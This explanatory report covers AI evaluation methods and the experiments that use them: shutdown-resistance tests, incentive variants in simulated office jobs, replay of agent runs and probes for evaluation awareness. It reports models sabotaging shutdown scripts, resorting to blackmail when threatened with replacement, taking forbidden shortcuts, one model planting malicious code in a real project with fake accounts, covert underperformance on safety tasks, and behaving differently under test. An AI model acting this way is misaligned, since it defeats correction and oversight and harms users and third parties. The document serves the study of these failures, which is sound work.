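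The text and the table pair the floors with opposite sides. In the text, agent A trained with sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. In the table, agent A turns left on grass and right on sand. One set of labels is presumably reversed, but the conclusion holds because agent A's turn follows the floor either way.

### Why language models resist shutdown

The suspected cause of a language model's behaviour is often a motive. An evaluator cannot change a motive directly, as they could move an object, but they can change the circumstances in which each possible motive would affect the model's behaviour.

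In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through maths problems. The models had received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the mechanism, sometimes even when it had been warned about the message and told to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also resisted, but less often. The models may have valued staying in operation, or they may have been trying to finish the maths problems, which the shutdown would have prevented.

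An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation in a similar environment. Its agent had to request problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end, so an early shutdown made the main task impossible. The shutdown message came with the third problem. A run counted as compliant only if the agent's next action was to request another problem. Palisade had used a looser standard, counting only successful sabotage as resistance.

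| Instructions | Shutdown comes | Gemini 2.5 Pro complies | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | Mid-task | 7% | – |
| Warning, with an order to comply | Mid-task | 84% | – |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | Mid-task | 100% | No resistance |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Mid-task | 100% | No resistance |
| Original instructions | After the task | 100% | 100% comply |

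Each Gemini result comes from 1,000 runs, and each OpenAI result from 500. A count of zero in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

Gemini complied in 7% of runs in the first row, but many of its actions in the other 93% were mild rather than sabotage, such as submitting the answers early or saving them. In some of the runs that were still non-compliant after the warning, the agent went further and tried to rename the shutdown file or remove its permission to run. Just before these actions, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. The team concluded that the instructions had set two goals without ranking them.

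The clarified instructions show that the unclear ranking helped cause the resistance, but not that it was the only cause, because a clear order might also override a weak preference for staying in operation. The last row is better evidence about the motive, because the team left the instructions unclarified and moved the shutdown to a point where no work remained. A model that valued its own survival would still have had a reason to resist, but no model resisted. The team accepted that a mild preference for survival could remain, and judged the environment too sensitive to wording to measure it.

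The team tested the threat to wipe the model only with the clarified instructions. If a survival motive matters mainly when the instructions leave room for choice, the threat would change the model's behaviour mainly under the ambiguous version. Testing both versions with and without the threat would have shown whether this is so.

### Replies to the ambiguity explanation

Clearer instructions also reduced resistance in Palisade's tests, without eliminating it. A later Palisade paper reported that other models, including xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the mechanism despite instructions not to interfere. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's clarified wording in its own environment, it worked less well than the team's wording. "Clear instructions" can therefore mean many different interventions, and the 100% figures come from particular wordings tested on three models.

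Other safety researchers accepted that the models were trying to finish their task but did not find this reassuring, because task-driven resistance to shutdown was the behaviour they had been worried about. A shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so an agent can resist one without a separate survival drive. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, are useful for nearly every final goal.

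Defenders of the DeepMind interpretation answered that the source of the goal matters. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can state in plain language that allowing shutdown takes priority. A goal that the model carried from one task to the next would be harder to override. The critics replied that such an instruction covers only the behaviour its writer foresaw, and that stronger models will find other unwanted actions that help with their tasks. The two sides largely agree about what caused the resistance in this environment, but disagree about whether such an instruction would work in others.

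In simulated company scenarios, most of the models Anthropic tested resorted to blackmail even when it gave them no explicit goal and removed every clear conflict except the threat of replacement. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests or suspicion of the scenario.

### Varying one incentive at a time

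The shutdown experiments used one environment and compared a few sets of instructions. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) applied the same eight variants to seven simulated office jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale services down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance approval that policy requires.

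Ten models attempted every variant of every job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the environment for signs of the shortcut, so the count didn't depend on how the agent described its own work. After two manual corrections, the count of runs with the shortcut was 86, or 5.1% of the total. The counts below are calculated from the paper's total and the differences it reports between variants.

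| Variant | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with a vague policy | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

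The drop from 17 to 1 is the clearest evidence of why agents took the shortcut. Policy permits it in both variants, so the difference suggests that agents took it because it was useful. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, an increase of 15.7 percentage points, but even then most agents stopped without completing the job.

Telling the agent that success was critical made no visible difference to how often it took shortcuts. But each of the two variants produced only four shortcuts, so even if all the runs were independent, the true rates could differ by about 2.6 percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore can't rule out that higher stakes double the rate, though an effect as large as that of a blocked route is unlikely.

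Eighteen of the 86 shortcuts came from variants in which policy permitted them, so the overall rate is not a rate of misconduct. More than half of the other 68 came from the variant with the blocked route.

The average effects also do not describe a typical model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none. Three of the seven jobs accounted for 73 of the shortcuts. When the official route in the budget job was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

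In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked variant on the three jobs with the highest shortcut rates. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy, stating the boundary in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. The last of these changed the available options instead of stressing the rule. Unlike the DeepMind team's clarified instructions, none of these changes eliminated the behaviour.

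### Telling a model that its target is real

An evaluator can test whether a model's own explanation for an action is correct. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted the code to a real project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

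Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked because it believed they were simulated characters in the exercise. If so, convincing it that they were real should have stopped the attack.

AISI announced the results of its investigation on 23 October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give the full account. Their main experiment had four steps:

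1. They stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code, and produced the kind of summary that agents use to continue a long task when the transcript grows too large.
2. They replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas", with neutral ones.
3. They made up to 16 further edits. Some stated that the maintainer was real or outside the authorised targets, some indicated that the agent was on the live internet, and some removed details that the model had misread as signs of a simulation.
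4. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. A simulator without internet access answered its commands, so it could not harm anyone.

Each model was run 25 times at each number of edits (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16). After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate in that condition is probably at least 86%.

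Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the accounts belonged to real third parties and told the model to undo its earlier actions. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from 25. The researchers rightly present this as a worrying failure, but the fall also shows that the summary could change the model's behaviour, so the model can't have been ignoring it altogether when the first 16 edits failed. It responded much more strongly to a direct prohibition than to facts that made the attack wrong.

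The edited summary was also contradictory. It described the maintainer as real and out of scope, but its ranked list of next steps still included submitting malicious code. Mythos 5 may have been following that plan. The plan alone can't explain the result, since Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the same summaries and never attacked. Still, removing the plan from the summary in some runs would have shown how much it contributed.

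#### Did the edits change the belief?

The experiment controlled the text of the summary but did not directly control what the model believed while it worked. The direct questions were meant to measure those beliefs, but they were asked in separate branches of the run, and a question can prompt a model to consider something it would otherwise overlook. Mythos 5 may have treated the maintainer as real when asked, but as simulated while it was attacking, or it may not have considered the question at all during the attack. In many of the attacking runs, it never mentioned possible harm to real people in its reasoning.

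The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions in which they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, only three still showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The plan may also cause the belief. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reaches conclusions that allow it to continue its task. They listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too.

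In another test, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of its attack. As the attack went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence probably doesn't explain the change. A language model rated the tool results from the 25 runs as evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six and evidence for a link in one. If the plan to attack does shape the belief, a monitor that relies on the model's stated reasons could mistake an attack for an innocent error. The evidence that it does is indirect, because the researchers didn't vary the model's incentive to finish the task while keeping the facts the same.

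In its own analysis, Anthropic changed the model instead of the text. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the recorded run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore doesn't account for the attack, though this comparison can't show which part of a model's training made the difference.

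### What an edit changes

Randomisation guarantees that the edit caused the difference between two groups of runs, but the evaluator usually wants to know the effect of one part of the edit. The DeepMind team's clarified instructions ranked shutdown above the task and also told the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second instruction because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, mistaking this for the way to accept a shutdown, and their strict standard counted stopping as non-compliance. Some of the rise in compliance from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the second instruction. Testing each change separately would have shown how much.

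Changes are sometimes hard to make separately. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking the official route also made the result depend on whether an agent could carry out the shortcut. An agent could leave the job unfinished because it had good intentions or because it lacked skill, so differences between models in that variant partly reflect ability.

Changing the stated purpose of a task can also change other things, such as how suspicious the task seems. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI test in which GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the instructions presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matched task as capabilities research. The framing evidently affected performance, but Marcus Williams suggested that the model may have found the safety tasks suspicious and not wanted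 to refuse them openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits that explanation but doesn't exclude deliberate sabotage. Describing some capabilities tasks in equally suspicious terms could separate the two explanations.

Edits can also make a situation so odd that the agent responds to the oddness. The maths problems in the shutdown tests were very easy, and the shutdown message was sudden and dramatic. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. It did so in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning, though there were fewer of these. Similarly, a person in an escape room who hears that taking a key will end the game might take it anyway, thinking the warning is part of the game. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by combining only compatible edits, but Mythos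 5 still identified contradictions in the summary.

An edit can also change an agent's behaviour by making it suspect a test. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more freely, while one that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may hold back. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often thought its environment was simulated. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 refrained from attacking partly because it more often thought its alignment was being tested. Clear signs of such suspicion were rarer in *Instrumental Choices*, appearing in 11 of 1,680 runs, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down. A later section covers attempts to detect unstated suspicion from a model's internal activations.

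Finally, an intervention can create a situation that the agent would never meet in use. Déletang and colleagues give the example of a lava tile appearing beside an agent. Ordinary runs contain no such event, so the analyst has to run new simulations from that point to learn what the agent does next. Such tests can show what the agent responds to, but not how often it will fail in use. Agent A reached the pill only about half the time because the researchers had mismatched the floor and the pill in half of the mazes. If only 5% of mazes were mismatched in use, it would still reach the pill about 94% of the time. To predict its failure rate, an evaluator would need separate results for matched and mismatched mazes and an estimate of how common each will be.

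## Replaying a run from a single step

A developer with a failed run often wants to know which step caused the failure. Replay tests a step directly: the evaluator restores the run to the point just before that step, changes something there, and lets the agent continue. If the replayed runs fail much less often, the step affected the outcome. Other methods are less direct. A judge that reads the whole record may be misled by later steps, and editing the instructions tests the agent's general behaviour rather than one step of one run.

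### How replay works

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program for this kind of test. In its main example, a customer tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund did the damage, but that step only carried out the decision the agent had made one step earlier.

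To test a step, the program does the following:

1. It restores everything the agent could see at that point, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages.
2. It makes one change.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end many times, because a language model chooses its actions partly at random.
4. It scores each outcome and calculates the failure rate with a confidence interval.

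To make the change, the program can redraw the action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier history, or swap in a different model from that step onwards. Anthropic used the last method when it restarted the Mythos 5 run with three other models. Shah relies mainly on redrawing, which introduces nothing that the agent wouldn't do by itself.

The number of continuations limits what the test can detect. If 10 out of 20 continuations fail, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 30% to 70%. With 100 failures out of 200, it runs from 43% to 57%.

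### Restoring the run and adding a placebo

The text of a run is easy to restore, but the environment the agent was acting in is harder. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing external services can prevent an exact comparison. Shah avoids this problem by using simulated tools.

The model's output may also vary between replays, even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove random choice. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at this setting and produced 80 different texts. The server's calculations varied slightly with its load, and a tiny difference was enough to change a word.

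A replayed run can therefore succeed even if the evaluator changes nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often this happens with agents doing office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding late orders. They collected 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat and seldom recovered from when restarted at the run's first irreversible action. Yet when they restarted these runs at a random step and replayed the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. An evaluator who compared a correction only with the recorded failure would credit the correction with these recoveries.

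Canale and Soulis therefore compare each correction with a placebo, which replays the original action at the same step. They asked 13 language models to read each failed run and propose one replacement action. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo, and the weakest model's by 32.3.

The evidence for any single run is much weaker, because each correction and each placebo had only five continuations. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Replacing the email led to success in 5 out of 5 continuations, compared with 1 out of 5 for the placebo. Even this 80-point difference is barely significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.048). Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and none of the five continuations from that change succeeded, compared with 3 out of 5 for the placebo at that step.

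A correction can repair a run even if it comes after the step where the mistake began. Suppose an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. An evaluator could repair the run by making the agent read the policy or pay the right amount. Canale and Soulis count both as correct because they measure whether a repair works, not where the mistake started.

### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

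After the program redraws step 1, the agent also chooses every later step afresh. If one of those later steps was the real mistake, the agent may now avoid it, and step 1 will seem to have mattered. Forcing a correct action at the decisive step does not have this complication.

Suppose a support agent takes three steps in each run. It looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and carries out the decision. The lookup always returns the same information, and the agent wrongly decides to give a refund 40% of the time. In the recorded run it gave the refund, so the run failed.

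| Step redrawn | Failure rate when later steps are redrawn too | Failure rate when later steps reuse their random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | 100% |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 40% | 40% |
| 3. Carry out the decision | 100% | 100% |

In the middle column, steps 1 and 2 have the same effect, a 60-point fall from the recorded failure, even though step 1 is harmless. More replays would only confirm that the two effects are equal.

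Shah solves this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. With 100 replays per step, the interval for the failure rate is about 31% to 50% for steps 1 and 2, and 96% to 100% for step 3. The method correctly picks step 2, the latest step with a clear effect. Shah calls this the point of commitment, because it is the last point at which a new decision could have rescued the run.

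However, the step that the rule identifies can depend on the number of replays. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance at step 3 of noticing its mistake and cancelling the refund. Redrawing step 3 then lowers the failure rate from 100% to 90%. With 20 replays, the interval for this small effect will usually include zero, so the rule will identify step 2. With 200 replays, the interval will almost certainly exclude zero, so the rule will identify step 3. An evaluator who wants to find the bad decision, rather than the last step with a small chance of correcting it, should also look at the size of each effect.

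The complication disappears at the last step, because there is nothing after it to redraw. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested agents acting as doctors in AgentClinic, a benchmark of simulated consultations. It kept everything up to the final diagnosis and redrew only the diagnosis, ten times per run. The earlier steps mostly determined whether the agent was right, but some diagnoses still changed between correct and incorrect, so a program can't predict success perfectly from the earlier steps alone. The paper estimates that the highest AUROC such a program could reach is between 0.89 and 0.95.

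### Reusing the original random draws

The last column of the table shows another way to separate the steps, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. The program redraws one step but reuses the random draws from the original run for every later step. After a redraw of step 1, the agent makes the same bad decision at step 2, so the harmless lookup has no effect.

Mahale compared the two approaches on a simulated chain of four steps. One step retrieves a document, and a later tool call follows the document 90% of the time. The document and the tool call affect the outcome equally, and the other two steps have no effect on it. When Mahale also redrew the later steps, a step with no real effect had exactly the same measured effect as the retrieval. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule selected the tool call every time, while the method with reused draws measured the largest effect at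 the retrieval in 52.

The two methods answer different questions, so Mahale doesn't conclude that either is wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed, while the other method finds the step whose own choice made the most difference. A developer who reports "the step that caused the failure" should say which of these they measured.

Reusing the random draws can also hide a real cause. In about one in ten of Mahale's runs, the tool call goes against the retrieved document. Replaying such a run with the same draw makes the tool call go against whatever the retrieval returns. The document's direct effect and its effect through the tool call then cancel exactly, so the retrieval appears to do nothing. A zero effect in one run therefore doesn't prove that a step was harmless.

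The method is also hard to apply to a language model. Changing one word changes the probabilities of the words after it, so the same random number may pick a different word. Mahale calculated that when two sets of word probabilities differ by 18%, even the best way of matching the draws gives the same word only 82% of the time. Mahale used artificial probabilities for these calculations and did not test them on a language model.

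### Failures that need two errors

Some failures happen only if two things go wrong. For example, an agent might misread a customer's order and then skip the check that would have caught the mistake. Suppose each error occurs 30% of the time, independently of the other, and the recorded run contains both. The failure rate then depends on which of the original errors the evaluator keeps:

- With both errors kept, the run always fails.
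- With one kept and the other step redrawn, it fails 30% of the time.
- With both steps redrawn, it fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

The two errors together therefore raise the failure rate by 91 points. Redrawing either step while keeping the other error lowers the failure rate by 70 points, so the separate effects add up to 140 points, far more than the total. If the other step is redrawn throughout, each error adds only 21 points, and the two effects add up to 42.

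The problem is worse for rare errors. If each error occurs 1% of the time, its effect is 99 points when the other error is kept but about 1 point when the other step is redrawn, so it looks either fully responsible or irrelevant depending on the comparison.

Shah's single-step test doesn't solve this. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, and this lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points. Redrawing only the second step lowers it by 70. The latest-step rule would attribute the failure to the second error alone, although both errors were equally necessary.

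#### Splitting the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids counting the same effect twice. The evaluator starts with every step redrawn and restores the original actions one at a time. Each step's value is the change in the failure rate when its action is restored, averaged over every possible order of restoring the actions.

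In the example, restoring an error first raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, or 21 points. Restoring it second raises the rate from 30% to 100%, or 70 points. Each error comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is (21 + 70) / 2 = 45.5 points. The two values add up to 91 points, the total rise from 9% to 100%.

Shah tested the program on a simulated case with this structure and a third step that did nothing. It estimated values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for the third step. The total was 0.909, compared with the exact answer of 0.91.

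For this validation, Shah planted the causes in small simulated programs and checked that the method found them. The results show that the calculation works when the answer is known and the structure is simple, but not that it will find the cause of a failure in a real agent's run with dozens of steps.

Longer runs also require more computation. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible combinations of kept and redrawn steps, so Shah tests a random sample of orders within a fixed budget. Even so, testing 50 orders with ten replays at each stage would take about 10,000 replays.

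Some combinations also make little sense. If an early step now looks up a different order, keeping the original later step might refund an order the agent has never seen. Mahale measured a similar problem in the four-step chain. When the retrieval changed but the evaluator kept the original tool call, the agent would have chosen that call itself only one time in ten.

### Deleting what the agent read

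Replay can also test the information an agent receives. Search tools usually rank documents by how well each one seems to answer a question, but an agent may need a document because it suggests the next search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. One passage names the governor as Linda Lingle but doesn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent wouldn't know whose party to look up.

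Researchers ran a search agent on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually need facts from more than one article. The agent could search up to four times and saw up to ten passages after each search. For each passage the agent read, they replayed the rest of the run without it. They then compared the effect of removing the passage with how much it helped a model that saw only that passage and the question.

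The two measures were almost unrelated. Over 23,322 observations, their rank correlation was −0.026.

| | Deleting it made the run worse | Deleting it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Not useful on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call the passages in the 35.7% group "bridge" documents, because they helped only through what they led the agent to do.

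According to the paper, the 35.7% follows from how few passages were useful on their own. Only 3.3% were, so nearly every passage that mattered had to fall in the bottom row. If the two measures were independent, that group would contain 35.6% of passages. A second test replaced the reader with scores from two standard ranking methods and put 27.2% of passages in the equivalent group, compared with the 27.1% expected under independence. This test is less affected by the skew, but it left out the 59% of observations on which the two ranking methods didn't clearly agree.

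"Made the run worse" is also a broad category, because it is based on a composite score that combines the quality of the final answer and the next search with the number of turns. A passage can count as helpful if deleting it adds one turn and changes nothing else. On average, deleting a passage improved the final answer by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Deletions therefore helped some runs and hurt others, and part of this variation may be noise. The researchers turned off random sampling, but that doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable. Replaying runs with nothing deleted would show how often they get worse anyway. The results also come from one fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger model might already know the governor's name.

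The evidence only partly supports the explanation for how bridge documents work. Names that were more common in relevant passages appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant passages. But within the first set, names from bridge documents reappeared slightly less often (5.1%) than names from passages that were also useful on their own (6.2%). One of these two groups was small, so the paper treats this comparison as inconclusive.

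Deleting one passage at a time will miss passages that can replace each other. If two passages both name Linda Lingle, deleting either one may change nothing, although the agent needs at least one of them.

Deleting an action can also make an unnecessary step look necessary. *TrajEvolve* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opens a cabinet, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes some clothes. If the evaluator deletes only the return and replays the other recorded actions, the agent is in the wrong room and the task fails. But the agent needed to return only because it had made a pointless trip to the bathroom. Failure after a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the task required the deleted step, though success does show that the recorded run could have done without it.

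### Estimating the effect of each step in coding runs

Replay clearly shows the effect of a single action when that effect is large. He and colleagues tried to use it on ordinary coding runs, where the effects may be smaller. Their full dataset contains 499 runs of the file-localization task that they also used to test judges.

Their method rests on three assumptions:

- **The log contains everything that influenced the agent's choice.** This fails if the software shortens a long transcript and discards part of it, which never happened in these runs.
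- **The model's random draws have nothing to do with the difficulty of the task or the state of the environment.** The records can't confirm this.
- **The environment gives the same result whenever the agent repeats an action in the same situation.** The researchers repeated 100 actions three times each, and the results always matched.

If these conditions hold, comparisons between different actions taken after the same history are free of confounding, and the evaluator can replay the run from successive points to see how the expected score changes. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success at the start, 80% after its first search and 30% after it opens the wrong folder, and then fails. The three parts of the run contributed +20, −50 and −30 percentage points, which add up to −60, the change from the initial 60% chance to the final 0%.

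#### When the agent always makes the same choice

This comparison works only if the agent's choice varies between replays. As Mahale points out, if the model always makes the same choice, redrawing it will show no effect, however important the choice was. He and his colleagues replayed ten points from three runs and found some variation in the next action at only five. They used four to six replays at each point, so they may have missed rare alternatives. An alternative that the agent takes 10% of the time has a 66% chance of not appearing in four replays.

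Where there is no variation, the method forces an alternative action, such as opening a related file, runs it in the real environment, and gives the agent the real result. Making up a result would instead test how the agent responds to false information.

Forcing an action adds the further assumption that the agent might plausibly have taken it if its choices were slightly more random. It shows what would happen if the agent did something it almost never does, whereas redrawing shows how the outcome depends on the agent's normal variation.

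#### Why no step stood out

He and colleagues estimated effects at 190 points in 38 of the runs. This took 1,901 replays and 12.7 hours. Only 5.3% of the effects had a p-value below 0.05, about what chance would produce, and none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.10.

The experiment could have detected only very large effects, because it normally used eight replays at each point. If the outcome were simply success or failure, even a drop from 8 successes out of 8 to 1 out of 8 would not, on its own, remain significant in Fisher's exact test after the correction. Only a drop to 0 would. The researchers measured the share of correct files found, which is more sensitive than pass or fail, but half of the points still showed no variation between replays.

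Detecting a change in the success rate from 50% to 70% at one step with 80% power would take about 93 replays on each side. At the study's pace, running 93 replays from each of the 190 points, which cover only 38 runs, would take about five days. Allowing for testing 190 effects at once would raise the number to about 220 replays per point and the time to nearly 12 days.

He and colleagues doubt that more replays would solve the problem. After they adjusted for the average score at each point, differences between tasks explained 64% of the remaining variation in replay results, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none. This suggests that some tasks are unpredictable throughout, with no single decisive step. But it doesn't rule out important steps in particular runs, which eight replays could easily miss.

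The agent also found all the required files in 94% of the 499 runs. An agent that overlooks a file at one step can often find it later, so most single actions may really have had little effect on the result.

Canale and Soulis found much larger effects with even fewer replays per step, but their task was easier in three ways. They chose failures that tended to recur, replaced actions with proposed corrections instead of random alternatives, and averaged the results over 62 runs. Using replay to show that a kind of correction helps on average takes far less compute than using it to identify the decisive step in one run.

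A developer who needs an answer for one run can test a few likely steps first, then repeat the test on the most promising one. The second test needs fresh replays because choosing the largest effect also favours lucky results. If ten changes all leave the success rate at 50% and each gets eight replays, the highest measured success rate will average about 76%.

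## Probes that mistake prompt format for awareness of a test

A model that recognises a test may act differently in it, so good conduct in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it is common in recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

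Awareness of a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that reasoned a lot about grading respected warnings more often in real use than in a comparable test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

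Success seemed to depend on what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it tested respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. However, the guesses were not randomly assigned, so the gap may be confounded. For example, a clearly worded warning could make both the purpose easier to guess and the warning easier to follow.

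These figures cover only what models write down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe. Researchers therefore also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

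To train a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers collect activations on prompts from tests and on prompts from ordinary use, which they call deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a simple recipe, which subtracts one average from the other:

v = average activation on test prompts − average activation on deployment prompts

The difference v is a direction in activation space. A new prompt with activation a gets the score a · v, and a high score counts as a sign of a test. Other researchers use logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best predict the labels.

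A probe trained to distinguish test prompts from real ones will use any feature that differs between the two sets. Benchmark questions usually follow a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, while real users mostly write free-form messages. The source of a prompt therefore determines both its label and its format, so a probe can score well by detecting format alone.

In a simplified example, an activation has only two numbers. The first is 3 if the prompt looks like a benchmark question and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model recognises a test and 0 otherwise. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats gets v = (3, 1) − (0, 0) = (3, 1).

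| Prompt | Activation | Score with v = (3, 1) | Score with v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | (3, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| Test written as conversation | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary request in benchmark format | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| Ordinary request | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, halfway between the scores of the two kinds of training prompt, this probe classifies the reformatted request as a test and misses the conversational test. If the researchers train on all four kinds of prompt instead, the test prompts average (1.5, 1) and the others average (1.5, 0). Subtracting these averages cancels the format component and leaves v = (0, 1), which classifies all four kinds correctly.

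### The two-by-two experiment

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran this comparison on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment crossed two formats with two purposes:

- **Tests in benchmark format** came from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.
- **Tests in conversational format** were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.
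- **Ordinary requests in free form** were users' first messages in ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Ordinary requests in benchmark format** were ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.

A probe could also have used length to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 groups by length and matched each group with an equal number of ShareGPT messages of similar length. This gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

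The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and free-form requests. The paired probe was trained on all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe, using activations from layer 24, labelled a prompt as a test. Other layers gave similar results.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
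| Tests, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests, free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

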